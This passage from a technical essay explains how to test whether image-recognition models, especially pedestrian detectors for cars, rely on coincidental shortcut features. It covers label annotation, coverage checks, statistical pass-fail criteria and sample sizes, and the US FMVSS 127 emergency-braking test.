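| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

By their reading, ImageNetBG meets none of the requirements, and Animals vs. Plants, which they built as a check with no usable coincidence, fails only the third. The line between passing and failing is not sharp, since a spread across methods of 2.96 passes and one of 2.16 does not. Part of Waterbirds' good result may also come from its agreement with Citybirds, which is to be expected because Citybirds is a copy of it that the team made with urban and rural backgrounds. The groups in NICO++ differ in accuracy, but its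 $K$ of −0.47 suggests that a shortcut is not the cause, which would explain why it ranks methods so differently.

Bell and colleagues advise developers to compute $K$ for their own data and pick the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. They compared this rule with two others, and it was best or tied for best on five of eight data sets. On one of those five, which contains household objects from around the world, it gained only 0.6 points over choosing the method with the best average across all benchmarks.

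The later criticism of CounterAnimal by Rubinstein and colleagues points to a problem that the first two requirements cannot catch. Groups can differ in accuracy, and methods in their scores, just because one group contains harder pictures. $K$ helps, but it depends on correct group labels and on how well the reweighting works. Removing or swapping the suspected feature, as Rubinstein and colleagues did with the backgrounds, is a more direct check.

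These requirements are for ranking training methods, but a verification team can apply the same idea when judging a single system. Before using its images, the team can train a deliberately faulty detector on data where stripes and pedestrians almost always appear together, train a second detector on data where they don't, and run both on the new images. If the faulty detector scores about as well as the second in all four groups, the team cannot use the images to detect the shortcut, so a pass would not be evidence that the real system avoids it.

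## Annotating the verification set and checking its coverage

Every image in the verification set needs an annotation for the correct answer, such as whether there is a pedestrian and where. It also needs one for every coincidental feature on the list, such as whether stripes are visible, which camera took the picture and whether the person is upright. Without the feature annotations, a team can count a detector's mistakes but can't group them by feature. For example, a detector that misses 100 of 1,000 pedestrians scores 90% whether it misses people everywhere or only away from crossings.

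Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2023), in *ASPIRE*, built a small test set of 15 ImageNet classes, annotating each image with its class and whether it shows a feature that usually accompanies the object, such as the dogs in front of a dog sled. Each class has 25 images with the feature and 25 without it. Three annotators each collected a third of the 750 images and then checked the other two annotators' images. An ordinarily trained network had an average accuracy of 74.3% but only 12.6% on its worst group, and computing the second figure requires the feature annotation.

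For staged photographs, the crew's log can supply most of the labels for both annotations, because the crew knows whether it put a person in the scene and whether there were stripes. Someone still has to check the pictures, since a passer-by may have walked into a scene logged as empty.

### Rules, annotators and adjudication

Annotators need written rules for cases where sensible people would disagree. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a requirement that the system locate every pedestrian to within 50 centimetres. Someone has to define a pedestrian's position, because a body has width and a parked van may hide half of it. Their sample rule is to record the part of the body closest to the roadway. The rule would also need to cover whether annotators should estimate that part's location when the van hides it. Coincidental features need rules too, for example on whether stripes count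 as present when the paint has worn away or the crossing is thirty metres behind the person.

Several people should then label each image independently. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of asking people to identify pedestrians in KITTI, a widely used collection of street scenes. One was to ask "Is the object a pedestrian?" Another was to split this into two easier questions, whether the object is a real human and what the person is doing. Eleven people answered each question, and the researchers collected eleven more answers when people disagreed strongly about one of the split questions. The third column below gives the average width of the 95% confidence interval for the probability that an object is a pedestrian.

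| Questions | Answers per object (average) | Interval width | Seconds of work per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 11 | 0.41 | 38 |
| Two questions | 22 | 0.29 | 57 |
| Two questions, extra answers for disputed objects | 33 | 0.26 | 78 |

The cheapest method introduced several hundred new errors, and the researchers conclude that low-quality relabelling adds more errors than it removes. They counted errors against their own most expensive labels. Those labels reuse many of the answers to the two questions, so the comparison somewhat favours the more expensive methods.

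The team should also measure how well its annotators agree. Raw agreement is misleading for rare features. Suppose two annotators look for wheelchair users in 1,000 images, each marks 50, and only 25 of these are the same. They agree on 950 images, or 95%, but on only a third of the 75 images that at least one of them marked. Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

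Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both annotators had marked images at random at the same rates. In the example $p_e$ is 90.5% and $\kappa$ is 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A low value often means the rule is unclear, in which case rewriting it will help more than hiring more annotators. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, panels that graded retinal photographs remotely agreed closely with a baseline procedure (weighted kappas of 0.92 to 0.96), and panels with a written rubric of features needed fewer rounds to reach consensus.

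Majority vote can settle the remaining disagreements, as can adjudication, in which experts discuss each case until they agree. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared such methods for diabetic eye disease. Hawkins and colleagues report that the same model made 30% fewer errors when measured against labels adjudicated by three retinal specialists instead of the specialists' majority vote. If the adjudicated labels were right, nearly a third of the model's apparent errors were errors in the majority-vote labels. That share would probably be larger for a better model.

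To save money, some teams send the expert only the cases where the graders disagree. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, two optometrists graded each patient's photographs and a senior ophthalmologist settled their disagreements. This procedure can't catch a mistake that both graders make, so it would be wise for the expert to also check a random sample of the cases where they agree.

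The graders in that study saw neither the AI's results nor each other's grades. This blinding matters because people tend to accept suggestions. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators classify objects with and without a proposed answer. The proposal raised the share who chose that answer by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects and by 6.1 points in one collection of street scenes, but did not raise it in KITTI. If the proposals came from the system under test, annotators would sometimes confirm its mistakes.

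### How label errors limit the test

Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong, at random. A perfect system will disagree with about ten labels in 1,000 images and so appear to make about ten errors. If the pass criterion allows at most four errors, the perfect system has only about a 3% chance of passing. To give it a 95% chance, the team would have to reduce the label errors to about two in 1,000.

Well-known benchmarks are far from that standard. Penquitt and colleagues found 206 pedestrians in KITTI with missing or badly placed labels, beside 896 original labels, even though they counted only clear cases that were large enough and outside the regions that KITTI users are told to ignore. Their 2026 study relabelled all of KITTI's object classes and ended up with 60% more objects, many of them small or distant ones that KITTI's makers had left out on purpose. With the new labels, RT-DETR-L, a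 detector trained on the original ones, fell from 78.5 to 27.3 on the usual 100-point accuracy measure, while Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector without that training, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Penquitt and colleagues describe model rankings as largely stable across their benchmarks, but these two changed places on KITTI. The choice of which objects to label can therefore determine which system passes, so the labelling rules should follow from the safety requirement, including the smallest size at which the system must detect a pedestrian.

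Wrong feature labels do a different kind of harm, because they move images between groups. The crossing collection of 10,000 images has 4,900 pedestrians with stripes and 100 without. If annotators mislabel the stripes 1% of the time, 49 of the 4,900 end up in the group without stripes, alongside 99 that belong there. The stripes rule gets every pedestrian without stripes wrong, but it would appear to score 33% on this group because it gets the 49 mislabeled images right. In a verification set with 500 pedestrians in each group, the same error rate would raise its apparent score only to 1%, which is another reason to collect equal groups.

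### Disputed images

Some images remain ambiguous even after adjudication. For example, a dark shape behind a hedge may or may not be a person. The team should decide how to treat these images before anyone sees the system's results. Otherwise, people who want the system to pass will be tempted to call its failures ambiguous.

The team could exclude disputed images from the pass-or-fail count and report them separately, or it could accept either answer. It could also be cautious and label every possible pedestrian as a pedestrian, but the system might then fail for missing someone who was never there. Excluding the disputed images seems reasonable if the team first counts them in each group. If annotators dispute 15% of the pedestrians away from crossings and 2% of those at crossings, excluding those images removes many hard cases from the group that matters most.

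Some wrong labels will turn up only after the test. Rechecking just the images that the system got wrong can only raise the score, because nobody is looking for bad labels among the images it apparently got right. It is fairer to give new annotators a mixture of both kinds, without saying which is which, and to apply every correction they make.

### Attribute labels from pretrained models

Labeling ten features on 2,000 images takes 20,000 annotations even with one annotator per image, which makes automatic labeling attractive. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues used CLIP to label attributes such as hats and glasses, then searched for combinations of attributes on which another network did badly (*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, 2025).

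CLIP's mistakes mix the groups, which usually makes a weak group look better than it is. The researchers correct for this with

$$e_{\text{true}}=\frac{e_C\,p_{\neg C}-e_{\neg C}\,(1-p_C)}{p_C+p_{\neg C}-1}$$

Here $e_C$ is the tested system's error rate on images that CLIP labels as having the attribute, and $e_{\neg C}$ is its error rate on the rest. $p_C$ and $p_{\neg C}$ are the fractions of those two groups that CLIP labels correctly. Suppose a detector misses 20% of pedestrians away from crossings and 1% of those at crossings. If 80% of the "no stripes" labels and 90% of the "stripes" labels are correct, the observed miss rates are 16.2% and 2.9%, and the formula gives the true 20%. When the denominator is close to zero, CLIP's labels carry almost no information about the attribute, and the method discards the result.

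People checked only 60 images per attribute to estimate the two shares, so an estimate of 80% could easily be ten points off. In the example, the corrected miss rate could then be anywhere from about 18% to 23%.

Gannamaneni and colleagues tested the method on 202,599 photographs of celebrities, using a network meant to recognise each as a person. The network failed on 69% of the women in hats. The failure rate estimated from CLIP's labels was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. For the other six groups compared, the correction overestimated the failure rate, in one case giving 69% when the true rate was 51%. The researchers argue that overestimating errors is safer than underestimating them. That is sensible in a search for weaknesses, but in a pass-or-fail test it could fail a system that should pass.

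The formula also assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to those of the tested system, but the researchers found that this is not always true. Both may make mistakes on dark or half-hidden figures, for example, and both may rely on the same shortcut. The exact formula has extra terms for this dependence, but the researchers left them out because estimating them takes too much human checking.

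A shared shortcut does the most damage when a model also supplies the ground-truth labels. Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian in 100 of 500 images taken away from crossings, and a labelling model that also relies on crossing stripes misses the pedestrian in 60 of those 100. Those 60 images are labelled "no pedestrian", so the detector is scored as correct when it reports no one. Its miss rate appears to be 40 out of 440, or 9%, instead of 20%. Automatic searches for label errors have a similar limitation. In the 2025 KITTI study, they overlooked up to 44% of the missing or misplaced pedestrian labels, and up to 66% under looser criteria that included smaller figures, mainly because the detectors used in the searches never proposed those people as detections.

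People should supply the correct answers and at least the most important features. A pretrained model is more useful for searching a large pool of images for likely exceptions, such as pedestrians without stripes, for people to label. The search will tend to return exceptions that are easy for the model to recognize, so it should not be the only source of them.

### Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance

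Once the set is annotated, the team can check its coverage. Hawkins and colleagues ask for four kinds of data requirement. Relevance means the data match the intended use, so images for a car should come from cameras mounted where the car's own will be. Completeness means the data include all the conditions the system will meet. A car that drives at any hour needs images taken in sunlight, under cloud, by headlights on country roads and under street lamps. Accuracy mainly concerns the labels. Balance concerns the number of examples of each kind. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for predicting acute kidney failure that was trained on patients of whom 93.6% were male, though doctors would use it for women too.

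If the data don't meet a requirement, the team must write down why the shortfall is acceptable. One example is JAAD, an open collection of pedestrian videos with extensive labels but a limited range of crossings. That limited range would be hard to justify in a test of crossing stripes.

These checks depend on accurate annotations. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) examines a requirement that no pedestrian in the data be more than 70% hidden. An image with a pedestrian 70.1% hidden fails, and so does one marked 70.0% if the annotator got that figure wrong. Nobody can judge this by eye to a tenth of a percentage point, so broad bands with example pictures are more realistic unless a simulator supplies the figure.

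Another property often required of safety data is representativeness, meaning that conditions are as common in the data as in use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, measure the mismatch partly by total variation distance:

$$D=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}|\pi_k-\theta_k|$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of the test data in category $k$, and $\theta_k$ is the share in real use. $D$ is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the test data and real use have no category in common. Because records of real use are limited, the method gives a range for $D$ instead of a single value.

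A verification set designed to break a coincidence will score badly on $D$. If the four crossing groups make up 49%, 1%, 1% and 49% of real scenes but 25% each of the verification set, $D$ is 0.48. The team should therefore apply $D$ to conditions it did not deliberately rebalance, such as weather and time of day.

### Choosing which combinations to fill

Completeness gets harder to check as the number of conditions grows. Hawkins and colleagues imagine a system that must recognise 43 kinds of road sign at 7 times of day, in 7 kinds of weather and at 8 levels of occlusion, from fully visible to 70% hidden. That gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might find that the set has no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. They accept that for most practical systems the data can't cover every combination, but the team must identify the gaps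 and explain why they are not a problem.

The number of cells depends on where the team sets the boundaries between levels. Occlusion, for example, is continuous, and dividing it into four levels instead of eight would halve the total. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that the standards leave such boundaries to field-specific rules or expert judgement. The team should set the boundaries before it counts the images, and place them where the system's task changes, for example where a number on the sign becomes unreadable.

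A team can also settle for covering smaller combinations of conditions, as the engineers of the braking system in a later section did with pairs. For the road signs, the smallest sets that would do this are:

| Every sign and condition appears | Images needed |
|---|---|
| At least once | 43 |
| In every combination of two | 344 |
| In every combination of three | 2,408 |
| In every combination of four | 16,856 |

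When 344 images cover all pairs, every sign appears in every kind of weather, but often only once. One image can reveal a gross failure, but it isn't enough to estimate an error rate. The count also leaves out any condition that nobody listed, such as the fog missing from the railway images described earlier.

The pattern of empty cells matters more than their number. Suppose 56 cells are empty, a third of one percent of the total. If they are scattered, results from neighbouring cells give a fair idea of how the system would perform in them. But if they are all the cells for the 40 mph sign in light rain, the set can't be used to test whether the system needs dry conditions to recognise that sign. Neighbouring cells don't fill this gap, because they contain either a different sign or different weather.

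The team should therefore first include enough images of every combination of a label and a listed coincidental feature to measure an error rate for each. Within each combination, it can spread the other conditions evenly to avoid new coincidences. It should then cover the combinations in which a mistake would be most dangerous. Hawkins and colleagues want verification data to concentrate on hard but realistic cases, such as fog, rain and ice together with an oncoming vehicle on the wrong side of the road.

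A cell may stay empty if its combination of conditions cannot occur or lies outside the operating domain. Rarity alone is a weaker reason, because rare combinations are often missing from the training data as well. If a combination is too dangerous to photograph, the team can fill the cell with simulated images and record that it did so. If the team can't fill the cell at all, it may have to exclude those conditions from the system's permitted use.

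## Setting pass-fail criteria and the number of images

Once the images are annotated and grouped, the team should write down the rule for deciding whether the detector passes, before anyone runs it on the images. Ferrer and colleagues advise choosing the metric before the models or even the data, and keeping it after seeing the results unless there is a very good reason to change. A detector that fails on one metric may pass on another, so a team that chooses afterwards can often find a metric that gives the result it hoped for.

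### From a hazard to a threshold

To set a criterion, the team starts from a hazard, meaning a way the system could contribute to harm. They then work out what the whole system must do to control the hazard, what the learned component must contribute, which quantity to measure, what value is good enough and how to count the results. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) follows these steps for a function that keeps a car in the centre of its motorway lane, using a network that finds the lane markings in camera images. The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at 31 metres per second in a lane 3.7 metres wide.

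| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car leaves its lane unintentionally or collides with something |
| Whole system | The car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The car's estimated sideways position may be off by more than 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row; the allowed chance of breaking this limit is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
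| Learned model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 |

Recall is the share of real markings that the network finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real markings. An ordinary engineering requirement, such as "when lane markings are visible, output their positions", does not specify how often a network may be wrong. Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore use a template with fields for the context, any condition, the metric, the acceptable value, the number of inputs, the allowed probability of failure and the confidence. They leave the confidence to later work.

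The weakest step is deriving an accuracy figure from 143 frames. Using a model in which errors tend to persist from one frame to the next, the researchers calculate that at most 2.7% of frames may be wrong, an accuracy of at least 0.973. They then relax this to 0.889, citing other safeguards in the car and offline test results, but give no figures for either. The relaxed threshold allows about four times as many errors, yet the limits on recall and precision still come from the stricter one. A further requirement limits the mean squared error in position to "0.66 m", but squared errors are in square metres. A mean squared error of 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 m, which is more than the perception requirement allows. Reviewers can find such problems because the whole chain is written out.

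The case study also shows why persistent errors matter. If errors in different frames were independent, a network that got 11% of frames wrong would practically never get 143 in a row wrong. Long runs of errors happen because their cause persists. Shahbeigi and colleagues note that a systematic failure triggered by particular inputs can continue with certainty, and that developers must eliminate such failures because no probabilistic guarantee covers them. Reliance on a shortcut is a failure of this kind, since a detector that needs crossing stripes will miss a pedestrian away from a crossing in every frame.

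For the pedestrian detector, the hazard is that the car hits someone the detector did not report. The wording of the safety requirement can itself allow the detector to rely on a shortcut. Hawkins and colleagues give the example requirement that, from 50 metres away, the component shall identify pedestrians "on or close to the crossing". A component that detects the crossing's stripes rather than people could fully meet this requirement. The wording suits a function that operates only at crossings, but for a car that drives elsewhere, the requirement must also cover pedestrians away from crossings.

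The camera system's pass-fail threshold depends on the rest of the car. Suppose the safety analysis allows the car to overlook one pedestrian in 100,000 encounters, and a radar detects 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians that the camera system misses. The camera system may then miss 1% of pedestrians. Hawkins and colleagues accept that such redundancy can reduce the requirements on the learned component. But if both sensors tend to miss people who are half hidden behind vans, the radar will detect a smaller share of the pedestrians the camera system misses, and 1% will be too lenient.

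The 1% should apply separately to each group, because people away from crossings need the same protection as people on them. Shahbeigi and colleagues similarly attach their requirements to parts of the operating domain, such as sunshine and rain, adding parts until they cover the whole domain. To test for shortcuts, a team would also have to divide the domain by coincidental features.

A complete criterion might then be: "In each of the four groups, the detector makes at most four errors in 1,000 independent scenes. A pedestrian scene counts as an error if the detector has not reported the person by the time the car must start braking. An empty scene counts as an error if the detector reports a pedestrian for long enough to trigger braking." The calculations below explain the numbers.

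### Which criteria a shortcut can pass

The table compares five possible measures. The first four detectors are those from the earlier two-by-two test, and the last two are extreme cases. "Original mix" means that 98% of the images follow the coincidence, as in the development data. The last column gives the share of matched pairs on which the detector's answer changes when only the stripes change. Half of the pairs include a pedestrian. For the detector that uses both cues, this share is based on the assumption that the stripes cause all of the difference between groups.

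| Detector | Average, original mix | Average, equal groups | Worst group | Gap between best and worst groups | Pairs that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes rule | 98.0% | 50% | 0% | 100 points | 100% |
| Body rule | 97.0% | 97% | 97% | 0 | 0% |
| Uses both cues | 98.7% | 91% | 80% | 19 | 17% |
| Misses half-hidden people | 96.8% | 93% | 80% | 17 | 0% |
| Never reports a pedestrian | 50.0% | 50% | 0% | 100 | 0% |
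| Wrong on 20% of every group | 80.0% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0% |

If the criterion is 97.5% average accuracy on the original mix, the two detectors that rely on stripes pass and the sound detector, the body rule, fails. Weighting misses more heavily than false alarms does not help. If a miss counts ten times as much, the stripes rule has a weighted error of 11 per 100 images and the body rule has 16.5, because pedestrians away from crossings are rare in this mix. Testing on groups of equal size reveals the stripes rule's flaw, but a criterion of 90% average accuracy across those groups would still pass the detector that uses both cues.

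A limit on the gap between groups would fail both of those detectors and pass one that is wrong a fifth of the time in every group. It also gives developers an incentive to make the detector worse at crossings, since that can close the gap. The share of changed pairs is the most direct measure of reliance on stripes, but a detector that never reports anybody gets a perfect score.

Only the body rule meets a requirement of 95% accuracy in the worst group. Worst-group accuracy therefore seems the best main criterion, with a limit on changed pairs as a second requirement where the team can make clean pairs. The gap is useful for diagnosis but should not decide the result. A detector that gives stripes a little weight could still pass on worst-group accuracy, but only if it is accurate enough with and without them.

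Small groups make the worst-group score misleadingly low. If a detector is right 97% of the time in all four groups and each group has 100 images, the lowest of the four scores will average about 95%. The team should therefore apply the statistical test to each group separately and should not treat the lowest observed score as an estimate of the true worst-group accuracy.

Misses and false alarms may need different thresholds. Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying on a single measure can produce systems that meet the criterion but behave in unintended ways. Ferrer and colleagues recommend against AUC for systems that must give a yes-or-no answer, because it does not depend on the cut-off at which the system will operate.

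### How many images a claim needs

Suppose the team wants evidence that the error rate in one group is below $p$. It assumes for the moment that the true rate is exactly $p$ and asks how likely a perfect result would then be. Each independent image has a probability of $1-p$ of a correct answer, so $n$ images will all be correct with probability $(1-p)^n$. The team chooses $n$ so that this is at most 5%:

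$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\text{which gives}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $p$ = 1% the formula gives 298.1, so the team needs 299 images with no errors. For 0.1% it needs 2,995. The number is approximately $3/p$. If the true error rate is higher than $p$, a perfect result is even less likely.

Here, "95% confidence" means that a detector with an error rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that a detector that passed has a 95% chance of being good, because that also depends on what share of the detectors tested are good. The result applies only to the kind of scenes from which the images were randomly sampled.

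The same formula shows why nobody can test the lane-keeping requirement directly. Demonstrating a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour would take about 300 million hours of driving without a failure, or some 34,000 years for one car. Engineers have to divide such a requirement into parts they can test.

Shortcuts that cause many errors are much easier to find. A detector that misses 20% of pedestrians away from crossings has only about a 1 in 800 chance of making no errors on 30 images of them. A few dozen images per group are enough to expose a gross failure, so the team can run a small pilot on separate images before paying for the full set. Showing that the error rate is low takes hundreds or thousands of images per group.

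### The cost of strictness

If the criterion allows no errors, a single unlucky image can fail a good detector. The team can allow $c$ errors and keep the same 95% confidence by collecting more images. It needs the smallest $n$ for which

$$\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\le 0.05$$

The left side is the probability that a detector with error rate $p$ makes at most $c$ errors. The table gives the number of images needed to show an error rate below 1%, and the chance that a detector with a true error rate of 0.1% will pass. The last row uses a round number of images instead of the minimum.

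| Errors allowed per group | Images per group | Chance of passing one group | Chance of passing all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 30% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 71% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 90% |
| 4 | 913 | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 99.6% | 98.5% |

With 299 images per group and no errors allowed, a detector with a tenth of the maximum acceptable error rate fails the test about 70% of the time. With 1,000 images per group and up to four errors allowed, it nearly always passes. Allowing errors does not lower the standard, because a detector with an error rate of exactly 1% still has only a 2.9% chance of passing each group. The larger test requires 2,804 more images in total.

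Even with the larger test, a detector whose error rate is only slightly below the threshold will probably fail. If its true error rate is 0.5% in every group, its chance of passing all four is under 4%. Developers therefore need to aim for an error rate well below the threshold, and the team should calculate the chance of passing before deciding how many images to collect.

The team does not need a statistical correction for testing several groups, because the detector must pass in every group. A detector that is too error-prone in even one group has at most a 5% chance of passing in that group, and having to pass in the others as well cannot raise its overall chance of passing. This holds even if results in different groups are related. A correction would be needed if the team could claim success for whichever groups passed, because each extra test would be another opportunity to pass by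 luck. With 299 images per group and a true error rate of 1% in all four, at least one group would pass by luck about 18% of the time.

Testing more features adds groups, and each added group is another chance for a good detector to fail. With ten features and 40 groups, and assuming independent results, the detector with a 0.1% error rate would pass in every group about 86% of the time under the four-error rule and almost never under the no-error rule. The number of images need not grow in proportion to the number of groups, because one image can count towards a group for each feature.

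The allowed errors also have to cover any wrong labels that remain after annotation. A detector can stay within the limit and still have an obvious defect, for example if it misses four people in 1,000 and all four are wheelchair users, in a group that contains only five of them. Shahbeigi and colleagues treat any reproducible failure found in validation as a reason to repeat the safety process. The team could similarly decide in advance that a detector fails if further images show that its errors have a common cause.

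### Counting scenes instead of video frames

At 30 frames a second, a pedestrian who is in view for ten seconds appears in 300 frames, all showing the same person in the same clothes on the same street. A detector that finds this person in one frame will probably find them in the next, so the team learns little more from 300 frames than from a single image. Finding the person in every frame therefore doesn't show that the detector's error rate is below 1%, even though the formula gives that result when each frame is counted separately.

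A standard approximation shows how much information is lost. With $N$ scenes of $m$ frames each, and a correlation of $\rho$ between the results for frames in the same scene, the number of independent images that would be equally informative is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For 50 scenes of 300 frames and a correlation of 0.5, this gives about 100, although the team has 15,000 frames.

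It is simpler to count each scene once, as the sample criterion does, so the 299 in the formula becomes 299 scenes. The pass-fail rule for a scene should reflect the danger. Hawkins and colleagues note that a system can ignore the brief disappearance of a pedestrian it has already identified, because people do not vanish. So a gap of a few frames need not count as a miss, but failing to report the person before the braking point should.

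A team that also wants an average miss rate over frames can calculate the rate's uncertainty by bootstrapping. Ferrer and colleagues describe this for speech, where several recordings may come from one speaker and ignoring that makes the confidence interval too narrow. For video, a program draws whole scenes at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original. It computes the miss rate over all their frames, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. The method fails when the detector misses nothing in the test set, because every redrawn set then also has no misses and the interval shrinks to zero width. The exact formula above still works in that case.

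Scenes can also depend on each other. If the same ten volunteers appear in 300 staged scenes, the results may reflect those ten people more than pedestrians in general. Photographing all four groups on each visit, as recommended earlier, does not make the images within a group depend on each other, because they still come from different visits. Most teams cannot stage 1,000 separate visits, but they can look for suitable scenes in recordings of ordinary driving or accept a weaker claim. For example, 59 scenes without an error are enough to show an error rate below 5%.

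### Analysing matched pairs

A matched pair counts as one trial, and the useful information is whether the two answers differ. Suppose a crew photographs 500 pedestrians with and without removable stripes:

| | Found without stripes | Missed without stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Found with stripes | 470 | 18 |
| Missed with stripes | 2 | 10 |

The answer changed in 20 pairs (4%), 18 in one direction and 2 in the other. If stripes made no difference on average, a change would be equally likely in either direction, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.0004 (McNemar's exact test). If the same detection rates, 97.6% and 94.4%, had come from two separate sets of 500 people, the corresponding probability would be about 0.01. Pairing gives stronger evidence because it compares the same person with and without stripes, so differences between people cancel out.

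The test shows whether stripes have an effect, but a pass criterion must limit how large that effect may be. Even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant with enough pairs, while a serious one can go unnoticed in a small sample. If no answer changes in 20 pairs, for example, the true share of changes could still be as high as 14%. To show that fewer than 1% of answers change, the team can use 299 pairs with no changes or 1,000 with at most four, as before. It should set separate limits for pairs with and without a pedestrian, because a changed answer can cause a collision when a pedestrian is present and needless braking when there is none.

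Some answers may change for reasons unrelated to stripes, such as a small movement of the camera. Photographing some scenes twice without altering the stripes would show how often this happens.

### Who sets the threshold

Hawkins and colleagues list three sources for risk acceptance criteria: the performance of an existing system, existing safety standards, and the views of stakeholders, including users and experts in the field. They add that society has often left vague standards, such as driving with due care, for an accountable person to interpret in each situation. When a learned component takes over, someone has to turn that judgement into a number at the design stage instead.

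Developers need a say in the pass-fail threshold because they know what is achievable and what the rest of the system can compensate for. But they also benefit from a lenient one, and the pedestrians who bear most of the risk usually have no part in the discussion. It seems reasonable for the people responsible for safety to set the threshold, for a regulator or independent assessor to be able to reject it, and for developers to argue their case before the test is run.

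People often object to such thresholds because a yes-or-no verdict discards information. Ferrer and colleagues strongly recommend confidence intervals over tests at a fixed significance level for this reason. Under the 1,000-image rule, a detector with four errors passes and one with five fails, although the evidence about them is nearly the same. With 95% confidence, the first has an error rate below 0.91% and the second below 1.05%. A detector with no errors also passes, but its limit is much lower, at 0.30%.

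The objection is a good reason to publish the error counts and intervals for every group, but a weaker reason to drop the pass-fail verdict, because someone must still decide whether to release the system. Without a rule fixed in advance, that person would have to judge whether 1.05% is close enough to pass, probably under pressure to meet a launch date.

### The US test for pedestrian braking

A public example of a pass-fail rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued it in 2024, after Congress ordered a rule in 2021. NHTSA estimates in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* that the standard will save at least 362 lives a year. The agency included tests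 in darkness because 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, which is an example of deriving a test condition from a hazard.

To meet the criterion for pedestrians, the car must warn the driver and brake in time to avoid touching a test mannequin. The table summarises the scenarios in *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, from the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

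| Scenario | Mannequin | Car's speed (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses from the right, in line with a point a quarter of the way across the car's front | Adult | 10–60 | Day |
| Crosses from the right, in line with the middle of the car | Adult | 10–60 | Day and dark |
| Crosses from the left | Adult | 10–60 | Day |
| Crosses from behind two parked cars | Child | 10–50 | Day |
| Stands in the car's path, facing away | Adult | 10–55 | Day and dark |
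| Walks ahead of the car in the same direction | Adult | 10–65 | Day and dark |

Testers run the dark scenarios with low beams and again with high beams, for a total of 12 combinations. They may choose any speed in the range, so a manufacturer cannot prepare for just one. The standard doesn't specify how many times to run each combination or how many failures to allow. A car that avoids the mannequin 95% of the time in each combination would pass one run of each only about 54% of the time. Yet 12 successful runs are weak evidence of reliability, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%.

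The standard applies to vehicles built from September 1, 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA announced a proposal to move these dates to September 2031 and September 2032 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The public can comment for 60 days after the proposal is officially published. Despite the announcement's title, the 2029 date remains in force until NHTSA issues a final rule.

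In 2024, NHTSA reported that many cars from model years 2019 and 2020 had repeatedly avoided the mannequin, even at speeds above those in its test procedures at the time. It now cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The threshold is also in dispute. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the manufacturers' association challenged the rule in court in January 2025 and that the case has been on hold since February 2025. The association's president had said that the rule would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. A road-safety group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) called the proposed delay unnecessary and dangerous.

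The pedestrian tests would expose a detector that relies entirely on crossing stripes. The standard allows at most two lines on the road within two metres of the car's path, and if there are two, they must be straight and parallel, like lane markings. The mannequin is therefore never on a striped crossing, so a car that brakes only for stripes would hit it.

A detector that uses both bodies and stripes could pass. The mannequin is upright and, except behind the parked cars, in plain view, and the tests take place in dry, clear weather, so the detector may not need the stripes to find it. The car might still brake for empty crossings, but the standard's two tests for false braking only have it drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars. In terms of the two-by-two test, the standard covers only the two groups without stripes. Repeating some of the pedestrian runs on a painted crossing,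 and then driving over the same crossing with nobody on it, would cover the other two. The standard also would not reveal a detector that relies on upright posture and misses wheelchair users.

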